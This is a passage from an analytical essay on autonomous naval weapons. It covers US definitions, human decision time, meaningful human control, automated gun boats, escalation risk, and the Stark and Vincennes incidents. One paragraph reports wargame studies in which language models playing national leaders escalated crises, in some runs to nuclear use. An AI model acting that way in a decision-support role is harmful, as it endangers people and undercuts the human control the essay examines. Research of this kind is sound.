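The directive limits a "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular flotilla, and excludes general classes and types of target. A doctrine statement covering "any low, fast air track without a friendly IFF reply" describes a class, so it does not count as an operator selecting a target. A ship that fires under such a statement without further approval is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon, however carefully the crew wrote the statement. If the captain instead selects four aircraft on the screen and the software chooses the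 interceptors and when to fire, the system is semi-autonomous.

This boundary can become unclear during an engagement. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for tanks that supposedly belonged to it. At sea, the four aircraft the captain approved as targets might split up and pass close to two others. The software would then have to work out which of the six were approved, and if it swapped the tracks of an approved and an unapproved aircraft, it would apply the approval to the wrong one.

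The table shows how one ship crosses between the categories.

| Setting | Who selects the target | Loop term | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves each shot | Officer, usually from a software recommendation | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Doctrine statement fires unless someone objects | Software, using the crew's rule | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Close-in gun in automatic, attack too fast to stop | Software | Out of the loop for that attack | Operator-supervised autonomous, if its design meets the definition |

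To move from the first row to the second, somebody turns a key or activates a statement, and the radar, missiles and software can all stay the same. The last row shows that the two sets of terms measure different things. The US category depends on what the designers intended an operator to be able to do, while the loop term depends on whether a person can do it in time. (For its approval process, the Pentagon treats a system as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is intended to work autonomously.)

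None of these definitions requires a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says this widely cited requirement "doesn't even exist", and Work agrees. Montgomery read the 2012 version of the directive as requiring a human either in or on the loop. The current directive supports Horowitz and Work, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not limit its autonomous category to supervised weapons.

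NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes an official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If firing a missile counts as such a decision, that would not be true, by the strict definition, of a ship in automatic mode. The same report describes targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. The definitions may also change, because the Pentagon was reviewing the directive when Tan wrote in July 2026.

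### How long a person has

Whether a person can usefully approve or veto a shot depends on the seconds available. Suppose a ship detects a missile at its radar horizon of 27.6 km, needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and must intercept no closer than 5 km. Its interceptor averages 900 m/s (all figures are invented). The time left for a person is

(*D* − *m*)/*v* − *m*/*u* − *c*

where *D* is the detection distance, *m* the minimum interception distance, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *c* the time needed to confirm the track.

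| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 5 km away | 75.3 s | 25.1 s |
| Interceptor's flight time to 5 km | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Time to confirm the track | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left for a person | about 60 s | about 10 s |
| Share for each of four simultaneous missiles | about 15 s | about 2.4 s |

An officer with a minute to decide can check the IFF response, ask the operator about the flight path and still order the shot. With only 2.4 seconds, the officer is still in the loop but can do little more than read the label and press a key.

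The last row assumes that the crew confirms all four tracks at the same time. If one operator has to confirm them one after another, the officer has only about 7 seconds for each of the slower missiles. With the faster missiles, the operator can confirm only one track before the last moment to launch.

Leaving time for a second shot, including 5 seconds to check whether the first one hit, cuts the 60 seconds for the slower missile to about 46. The faster missile again allows only one shot.

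The officer could approve all four engagements with one key press, and would then have about 10 seconds to make a single decision about the faster missiles. The system would still be semi-autonomous under the US definitions if the four were a discrete group that the officer had selected. But if one of the four tracks is a friendly aircraft, the officer has to spot it among the others in those 10 seconds.

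Detecting a missile earlier helps more than having the crew react faster. If an aircraft detects the 900 m/s missile at 60 km and sends the ship a track good enough to fire on, the time available to a person rises from about 10 seconds to about 46. A high-flying airliner, which the radar can detect from much farther away, still leaves about 20 minutes. The shortage of time therefore supports automatic fire against low, fast tracks that appear late, and a crew can write its doctrine statements to cover only those. It gives much weaker support to automatic fire against every unidentified aircraft, although an aircraft that takes off from a nearby airport will also appear late.

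### Two standards for enough control

A person can be in the loop and still control very little, so many people prefer a standard based on the quality of control. One contested standard, meaningful human control, requires people to understand and effectively direct a weapon's use of force. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If the crew wants to fire because a contact is attacking, the system should hold fire when the facts show that the contact is an airliner. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects.

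Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An automatic system could satisfy the tracking condition if its sensors and rules reliably excluded airliners. The condition may not be met when an officer takes 2.4 seconds to approve firing on a wrongly labelled track, because the fact that should have stopped the shot never affected the decision. Tracing is in doubt on any ship where nobody understands how the active doctrine statements interact.

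Critics can fairly ask whose reasons the system should track. A captain wants to protect the ship and a government may want to avoid a war, and these aims can conflict over the same contact. Tracking is also a matter of degree. A system that holds fire for 999 airliners in 1,000 responds to the right reasons most of the time, but the tracking condition does not specify whether that is enough. A navy could also claim to satisfy the tracing condition by giving an officer a short course and a form to sign.

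Work objects to a stricter version of meaningful human control, in which people must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon at any step. That version would rule out many weapons that navies have long accepted. Fido, an American torpedo that Work dates to 1943, was dropped from an aircraft and then homed in on submarines by sound. His objection is strong against a rule that requires a human in or on the loop, but it doesn't affect tracking and tracing, which don't require one.

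The American standard requires weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan reports that the US Mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement varies with the environment. This flexibility is useful at sea. Requiring human approval for every shot makes sense when a destroyer is passing through a crowded strait in peacetime, but could get the ship sunk when four fast missiles come over the horizon.

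But Tan and Montgomery both point out that nobody has defined "appropriate". The department that wants the weapon also decides whether the level of judgement is appropriate, so an outsider has no fixed standard to hold it to. The words "designed to allow" are weak as well, because a console can allow judgement that its operator has no time to exercise. (The directive separately tells the people who use these weapons to take appropriate care.)

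Tracking and tracing are vague too, but a navy could turn them into tests. For tracking, it could replay recorded traffic that includes airliners and count how often the whole system, crew included, would have fired at one. For tracing, it could stop the replay and ask the watch officer what the active doctrine statements will do next. An officer who is often wrong doesn't understand the system well enough to direct it. The Pentagon could use the same tests to define "appropriate" in the American phrase.

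### A boat that aims for itself

A trial by the British arms company BAE Systems shows how much these terms capture. According to Naval Today, citing the company's own account, BAE installed its Nautomate control system on a 14-metre fast boat that had not been built for autonomous operation. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and pursued it. In the other, a person identified a target as a threat and authorised the engagement, and the system then aimed and fired a remotely operated gun.

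BAE says the system scored direct hits from about twice the distance at which a former Royal Marine got comparable results operating the gun manually, and that it used less ammunition. Naval Today's report doesn't give the number of shots or targets, and it mentions only one human gunner. The results concern aiming accuracy and don't show how well the operator could tell a threat from a fishing boat, or whether the operator ever refused to authorise a shot.

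In the firing scenario the human was in the loop, and the weapon was semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selected the individual target. The tracing condition seems easy to satisfy because one person identified the threat and approved the shot. The tracking condition depends on what the system does after approval. A vessel travelling at 60 knots, the boat's top speed, covers about 300 m in ten seconds, so another boat could enter the line of fire. BAE says the gun was authorised to fire only at the designated target, but the software has to keep the designation attached to the right vessel. If it swapped two tracks, the gun could fire at the wrong boat, and more accurate aiming would make a hit more likely.

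BAE demonstrated the two scenarios separately. On a real patrol, a navy might combine them, so that the boat picks out a suspicious vessel, chases it and then prompts an operator for permission to fire. The operator would still select the target in the legal sense, but the software would already have singled it out, and the operator might have to judge it from a camera image taken during a high-speed chase.

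BAE Systems has promised to keep a person in this role since at least 2019, when it announced an earlier armed boat and said there would "always be a highly-trained operator in the loop", according to the announcement carried by Defense-Aerospace. Its brochure *Nautomate® Intelligent autonomous control system* advertises operation from remote control to "completely autonomous", but this refers to control of the vessel, not the release of its weapons.

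On an uncrewed boat, the person who approves or vetoes a shot may depend on a radio link, a problem that crewed warships mostly avoid. TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in an exercise off Hawaii, where an uncrewed Saildrone vessel fired two missiles through a remotely operated combat system and people made the decision to fire. If the link fails, a boat that needs approval can't fire, but a boat that fires unless somebody objects can do so with nobody able to veto the shot, unless its designers have made it hold fire whenever it loses contact.

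## Arguments for automatic firing and the risk of escalation

A boat that can fire with nobody able to veto the shot sounds reckless, but crewed warships already carry guns that can work this way for a few seconds at a time. Navies justify them as self-defence. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.
2. If the ship doesn't fire in time, people aboard will probably die.
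3. A machine doesn't tire or panic, so it will respond at least as well as a crew under attack.
4. At sea the target is usually a missile, and few civilians are near.

Supporters conclude that a captain may let the ship fire automatically during such attacks. The argument fails if any premise is false. For example, if there is time to ask a person, asking adds little risk to the ship. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that automatic firing won't cause more deaths elsewhere, for instance by starting a war.

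### USS *Stark*: a crew that had time

In the previous section's time budget, an officer had about a minute against a slower missile and ten seconds against a faster one, so some attacks are too fast for human approval. The attack on the American frigate USS *Stark* seems to have been one of them. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said that there had been only a few seconds to act and that the close-in gun was being switched to automatic.

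Investigators found otherwise. The navy's formal investigation, in the copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) supplied to a records requester, gives these approximate times:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain tells the tactical action officer to watch an Iraqi aircraft that other units are tracking |
| 20:50 | The close-in gun's operator leaves for the toilet |
| 20:58 | *Stark*'s own radar detects the aircraft |
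| 21:03 | A sailor asks to send the pilot a standard warning, and the officer answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information centre notices |
| 21:07 | The aircraft launches the first missile, and the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | The aircraft launches the second missile, and *Stark* sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

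The crew had eleven minutes between radar contact and the first hit, and about four after the aircraft turned. The gun stayed in stand-by throughout, with nobody at its controls. The ship's second in command had come in to discuss administrative matters and was sitting at the weapons console when another officer needed it. The aircraft's identity was not in doubt, since *Stark* had received reports that it was Iraqi and flying a ship attack profile, but the officer misjudged what the pilot would do.

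Supporters of automatic firing might use the *Stark* case to argue that if crews waste the time they have, the gun should be on automatic by default. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis of the attack, gives this argument some support. It concludes that the gun might have stopped both missiles in automatic mode if the ship had also turned to let it fire. But the gun had begun searching for targets even in stand-by, and there was no indication that it detected the missiles.

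The gun would have had to be automatic by default, because a crew that sees no threat has no reason to switch it to automatic. A week after the attack, Summers (1987) argued in *Stark Tragedy* that Brindel would have been "derelict" to use automatic mode, since friendly aircraft were common in the region. The Naval Institute's analysis confirms that Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. Summers's objection is strong against a setting that covers aircraft, but much weaker against one that fires only at missiles, provided the system can tell the two apart.

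### USS *Gravely* and the Red Sea

A better example of too little time came on 30 January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had fired towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East, announced the interception without naming the weapon the ship used. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* then reported, citing four officials, that the missile had come within a mile of the ship and that the close-in gun had destroyed it. This was the gun's first use since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles in late 2023. They had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

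A missile flying at 300 m/s, the slower speed in the earlier examples, covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. Nobody can reconsider the target's identity in that time, so any useful human decision must have come earlier. It is still unknown whether USS Gravely's gun was in automatic mode, since a crew that had followed the missile for a minute could have approved the engagement in advance. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed the gun had been used but declined to explain why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons.

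Such close calls seem to have been rare. American destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen since October 2023, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* counts *Gravely*'s as the second time a Houthi weapon had come close enough for a coalition warship to use its guns. The first was on 9 January, when the British destroyer HMS *Diamond* shot down seven drones. The mode it used is also unknown. At eight miles, the 300 m/s missile is more than 40 seconds away, and the order to fire an interceptor comes earlier. Ballistic missiles are much faster, though, and the distance of an interception doesn't show how long the crew had been watching the target.

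### The 2026 war with Iran

American destroyers faced larger attacks in 2026. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that *Spruance* destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) credits *Frank E. Petersen Jr.* with warding off scores of missiles and drones. According to *Destroyer That Has Been Deployed Longer Than Any Since WWII Returns Home* (Ellis-Jones, 2026), *Michael Murphy* received a unit citation partly for defending against such attacks, and open-source intelligence indicated that it and *Petersen* came under heavy fire in the Strait of Hormuz.

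In May, *Truxtun* and *Mason* entered the Gulf through what defence officials called a sustained barrage of small boats, missiles and drones. The officials said neither ship was hit, according to WTKR's *USS Truxtun homecoming*.

The accounts of all five ships leave out whether a person approved each shot, vetoed any, or left a weapon on automatic. The same is true of most of the Red Sea engagements. In *Ocean Warrior Defenses*, an admiring article from May 2026, Osborn states that no American warship had been hit in either place and that threats seldom got past the outer layers of defence. If this is right, it is good evidence for layered defence, but not evidence that automatic firing saved the ships, because the crews may have approved every shot. The navy could help settle the question by publishing how many shots it fired in each mode, without revealing any weapon's range or speed.

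### Crews, machines and bystanders

After *Stark*, it is plausible that a crew will die if its ship doesn't fire, but a ship can also defend itself with decoys such as chaff. *Stark* also failed to launch chaff, which the Naval Institute's analysis suggests could have worked even very late. Launching chaff by mistake is far less likely to kill an airliner's passengers than launching an interceptor, although a missile drawn away from a warship may hit a merchant ship nearby. A navy that worries about slow crews could therefore automate its decoys well before its missiles.

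Machines don't tire, and this matters on a long deployment. *Petersen* was away for 301 days and spent more than 106 of them without a scheduled port call, according to Military Times' *First elements of USS Abraham Lincoln strike group return home* (2026). But people still maintain and set up the machines. *Stark*'s gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for training or calibration in almost two months. The operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had turned off its audible alarm, which he said went off too easily. A tired crew can make mistakes like these long before an attack, and an automatic system will then act on them immediately.

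Automatic systems fire without hesitating, but hesitation sometimes keeps a crew from shooting down an airliner. Ships using the same doctrine statement will also all react the same way to an odd radar picture, whereas different crews may react differently. If the doctrine statement has a fault, the navy can correct it on every ship once it is found, but until then all the ships using that statement share it.

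The premise about civilians is reasonable in an empty stretch of ocean but poor in the Gulf, where in 1985 an American warship nearly shot down an Iranian 747 carrying pilgrims to Mecca, according to an officer's account in Time. Friendly aircraft are also at risk. Apache helicopters and other aircraft supported *Truxtun* and *Mason* during the barrage, so people were probably flying near the drones and missiles. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter (see the next section).

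All four premises hold together best for a close-in gun firing at incoming missiles, and worst for automatic fire at aircraft.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

The legal basis for firing in self-defence depends on a similar distinction. American rules of engagement define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force. A missile flying at the ship is part of a hostile act. A fighter that turns towards the ship with its radar on may be showing hostile intent, or its pilot may just be curious, lost or looking for another ship.

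A commander may respond to either. *Stark*'s orders made the captain responsible for defending the ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one, and included the statement "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also set out graduated steps to take before firing. The crew was to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, and keep asking until the answer was satisfactory or a warning became appropriate. A warning was due if the aircraft kept closing without replying, if its intentions remained unclear, or if it gave a harmless answer and then manoeuvred "in a threatening manner".

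A programmer can easily encode the first of these conditions, because software can detect a missing reply and a shrinking distance. "Threatening" is much harder to encode, because the same turn can mean different things depending on who is at war, what the pilot has been told and what happened the day before. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American. Summers adds that Iraqi and Iranian aircraft had often locked their radars on to American ships and always veered away when warned.

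Suppose a doctrine statement had made the ship fire at any military aircraft that turned towards it and locked on. If 20 (an invented number) of the 330 missions had met those conditions, along with the flight that attacked *Stark*, the statement would have saved *Stark* but also caused the shooting down of 20 aircraft whose pilots had no plan to attack an American ship. Stricter conditions would have spared some of those aircraft, but might also have let the real attacker through.

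Even knowing exactly what the pilot intended might not have helped much. He apparently mistook *Stark* for an Iranian vessel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. He meant to attack a ship but had no quarrel with the United States, so the best response before he launched was to tell him the ship was American.

The destroyer USS *Coontz* had done that three days earlier. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards them. The radio call is the easiest of these steps to automate, and a mistaken call kills nobody. A computer could have sent *Stark*'s warning at 21:03, when the sailor first asked to send it.

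### How one shot becomes an exchange of fire

Critics of automatic firing worry most about a ship firing in error. An aircraft might make an ambiguous approach, a sensor might malfunction, or the tracker might create a false track in the direction of another navy's ships. The system would fire within seconds. The other side would detect an incoming interceptor with no apparent reason for it, and its own automatic defences would respond, perhaps by firing at the ship that launched it. The first ship would then detect a real attack and fire again. Each side could justify its response as self-defence, but the two countries would be fighting because of an error that neither government knew about.

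Speed matters because leaders need time to find out what happened. Suppose they need ten minutes to reach each other, and each missile takes 80 seconds to arrive. If each side's system reacts in 20 seconds, the two sides fire a missile every 100 seconds, or about six before their leaders can speak. If a person takes another 200 seconds to check before each reply, they fire about two.

But this cycle needs targets whose loss the other side would avenge. If both systems fire only at incoming missiles, one of them shoots down the first real missile and neither has anything left to fire at. A false track then wastes one interceptor, though that interceptor may still alarm anyone it flies towards. The danger grows when a system is allowed to fire automatically at aircraft, boats or launch sites, because those shots kill people. The escalation argument is therefore strong against automatic retaliation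 and fairly weak against a gun that fires only at munitions a few seconds from the ship.

The fighting in June 2026 moved at a slower pace. CENTCOM (2026) announced that on 5 June its forces had shot down four Iranian attack drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iran fired seven ballistic missiles towards Kuwait and Bahrain hours later. American forces also struck Iranian coastal radars, in what CENTCOM described as a defence against further attacks at sea. The announcement names no ship, and it is unknown whether any weapon fired automatically. The gap of several hours gave leaders on both sides time to decide whether to stop, but they kept fighting.

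### What wargames have found

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame set in East Asia. The players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow. They used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The team also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

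One wargame can show that such a path is plausible, but not how often it would happen. The players were also people imagining what machines would do. The finding about signals is perhaps more useful to navies. A captain who switches to automatic may hope to warn an opponent off, but the opponent can't see a switch in the combat information centre. Unless somebody announces the setting, it adds to the risk of escalation without deterring the opponent.

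Newer studies mostly put language models in the role of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model play eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful ones to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026) found no more restraint in later models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, he had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises, and in 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons.

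Without human players for comparison, it is hard to know how much of this comes from the models and how much from the game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared model-simulated teams with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

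These results are a good reason not to let a language model advise a fleet commander in a crisis without checks. They are weak evidence about a close-in gun, which follows fixed criteria and doesn't choose among 27 policies. A more relevant experiment would have trained crews face the same ambiguous approach with and without automatic mode available, while a second team decides how the other side responds. It could measure how many ships were lost because firing was too slow and how many exchanges of fire began by mistake.

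### Limits on automatic fire

One way for navies to reduce the risk without giving up speed is to allow automatic fire only at incoming munitions, so that people are not intended targets. How well this works depends on correct identification. A small propeller-driven drone may resemble a light aircraft, so the rule is safer when it covers only fast, low missiles than when it covers everything a navy calls a munition.

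Narrow zones and short periods reduce the number of innocent aircraft that can meet the firing criteria, as the airliner example in the previous section showed. Short periods also leave the ship without automatic defence the rest of the time. If a setting is active for two hours a day and an attack is equally likely at any moment, the setting will be active for only one attack in twelve. Crews therefore need some idea of when an attack is likely. *Truxtun* and *Mason* could expect one during a passage through a contested strait in wartime. *Stark* was on a routine patrol, and its crew had received an intelligence warning of indiscriminate attacks, with no specific time.

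Communication between governments is too slow to stop the first shot, but it may prevent the third or fourth. It works only if the two sides can establish what happened, which takes time even when they want to. In September 2026, Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026) reported the claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a day later its *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026) reported the American denial. If two governments can't agree on whether a ship was hit, they will struggle to agree on whose software fault caused the first shot. Quickly sharing recordings would help, though navies are reluctant to reveal what their sensors can detect.

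Rules agreed before a crisis avoid some of this difficulty. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. Such an agreement makes ambiguous approaches rarer, which helps human crews and automatic systems equally, but it does not prevent false tracks.

### A ship with nobody aboard

The argument for automatic firing rests at least partly on the premise that a crew will die if the ship doesn't fire. That premise is false for an uncrewed ship, because a missile hit would destroy the hull and its cargo without killing any sailors.

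The break-even formula from the section on weapon assignment, *F* / (*F* + *V*), shows the effect. *F* is the loss from destroying a friend, and *V* is the loss from letting a hostile through. When both were 10, the threshold for firing was 0.5. If an uncrewed ship is worth only 0.5 on the same scale, *V* drops to 0.5 and the threshold rises to 10 / 10.5, or about 0.95. A navy that copied a destroyer's firing settings to an uncrewed ship would risk shooting down an airliner to protect equipment.

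An uncrewed ship can also hold fire until it is attacked, which removes most of the doubt about hostile intent. *Stark* was under orders not to absorb a first attack, since that attack might kill the crew. A government may also find the loss of an uncrewed ship easier to tolerate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg likewise found that players responded less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

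Two arguments partly restore the case for automatic firing on uncrewed ships. An uncrewed ship that never defends itself is an inviting target, and a navy that loses enough of these ships may lose the battle and the sailors who depended on them. An uncrewed ship may also be guarding a crewed one. If a missile is heading for a destroyer with 300 people aboard and the uncrewed ship beside it is best placed to shoot the missile down, *V* includes those 300 people, and the original argument applies.

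Neither reply justifies firing automatically at aircraft that may have people in them only to save the uncrewed ship. Shooting at an incoming missile is different because, if the identification is right, the shot endangers few people, whether or not anyone is aboard the ship. The setting on an uncrewed ship should therefore depend on what it is protecting, which can change within an hour as other ships join it or leave. Someone must decide beforehand what the ship will do if the last crewed ship has gone and the radio link has failed.

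## Mistaken shootings and what investigators found

Every limit on automatic fire described so far depends on a person or program identifying the target correctly. American forces misidentified targets with fatal results in 1988 and 2003. They made the same mistake in December 2024, and two airmen survived only because they ejected. Official investigations make it possible to compare what the sensors recorded in each case with what the screens showed and what the crew believed. The mistakes had different causes, but each time the side that fired already had information that should have stopped the shot. Either the information had not reached the people or program making the decision, or nobody had looked at it.

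### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Aegis system had recorded its sensor data and many of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty could check the crew's testimony against the data in the computers at each moment. Times in the table are Greenwich Mean Time, and distances are in nautical miles.

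| Time | What the ship's computer recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 ft, just after take-off | Crew labels the aircraft as assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Identification supervisor announces a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turns away |
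| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Missiles hit |

The airliner climbed throughout its flight and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway. It answered every recorded IFF interrogation with Mode III code 6760. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

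An operator who selected the track could read its height, speed and IFF code on a small text display. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show height in real time, but they did show the label "F-14", which an operator had attached to the track. One of the screens also showed the airway as a single line. The captain knew that airliners usually kept to the middle of an airway, so he took the aircraft's position, three or four miles off the line, as a sign that it was not an airliner.

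The airliner first received the label "unknown assumed enemy" only because it had taken off from Iran. Standing instructions required American ships in the Gulf to give that label to every track that started there. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, afterwards ordered the instruction corrected.

#### The IFF reading

The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of an IFF reply from another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and interrogated it from a separate panel. That panel accepted replies only from an area set by the operator, called the range gate, which did not move with the selected aircraft. He did not move the gate for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the panel kept accepting replies from the airport area, so a reply from an aircraft there appeared to come from the airliner.

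The reply was code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, and the ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. An aircraft on the ground there would normally have been below the ship's radar horizon, but that day a layer of air near the surface trapped radio waves and carried them much farther than usual.

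The ship's main IFF record, which ties each reply to a track, never held a Mode II code for the airliner. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. After the announcement, another operator, the tactical information coordinator, interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but it stayed labeled as an F-14. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification. The supervisor had checked the airline timetable, which didn't help because the flight was 27 minutes late.

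It was reasonable to worry about an F-14. Iran had moved at least one to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. But the timetable listed ten civil flights from the airport for 3 July. Even if F-4s also flew two patrols a day, roughly their rate in early June, civil departures would outnumber fighter patrols by about three to one. This comparison is not in the investigation, and the gun battle in progress made a military aircraft more likely than on an ordinary morning. Still, like the earlier silent-contact calculation, the comparison shows how much identifying an aircraft depends on what is normally in the air.

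#### The reused track number

*Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* reported it as 4131, and the system kept 4131, which freed 4474 for reuse. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away, as 4474. Anyone on *Vincennes* who called up 4474, still thinking it was the suspicious aircraft, would have read another aircraft's height and speed.

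One operator selected 4474, the airliner's old track number, for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to a strike aircraft flying at 11,900 ft and 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a track crossover on the data link, but he found only that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. His finding doesn't cover a person using the old number. Two of the crew's errors are consistent with that mistake. The ship's report after the shooting gave the target's speed as 445 knots, though the computer never recorded the airliner much above 385. Another operator remembered it at 12,000 ft when the computer had it at 8,400.

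That is still an inference, and a weak one about the descent, because a person can't tell from one brief look at a number whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. It is also impossible to check what the captain and his two senior officers selected, because the system did not keep data from their consoles.

#### The descent that never happened

The captain received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, some 20 seconds before he turned the key. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting, and by one account eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own text display would have shown a steady climb.

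Fogarty suggests two explanations. The coordinator may have read out only the distance, which was falling, and his listeners took it for height, or he may have mixed up the two numbers. A navy medical team offered a third, which it called "scenario fulfillment": a person under stress who is already sure that an attack is coming may unconsciously fit the data to that belief. The evidence does not show which explanation is correct, and more than one could be.

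Three other people in the room supported the coordinator, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that they may not have reached the same view independently, because they were listening to the same voice circuits. The airliner's fall explains at least one memory. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers recalled a height of 7,800 ft at 6 miles, and the airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

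The senior air-warfare officer relayed the report of a descent to the captain without checking the readout on his own console. He later said he knew the people reporting it and had no reason to doubt them. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 ft, outside its normal air corridor.

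#### Who fired, and who could have objected

The captain made this decision and turned the key. The missiles did not launch automatically under a doctrine statement. The only working close-in gun was in automatic mode, but its hold-fire setting was on. A junior officer had to press a sequence of buttons before the missiles could launch. He repeatedly failed to complete it, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon.

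The captain had asked his headquarters to approve the engagement, and it agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The headquarters had no usable live data link, so it could judge the situation only from reports from *Vincennes*.

The crew of *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. Their captain judged it no threat because of the distance at which it would pass his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. One of his sailors took it for a regular airline flight, and another remembered people in the room shouting about a commercial aircraft. None of this changed what happened on *Vincennes*. The captain of *Sides* also had an easier judgment to make, because the airliner was flying towards *Vincennes* and not towards his ship.

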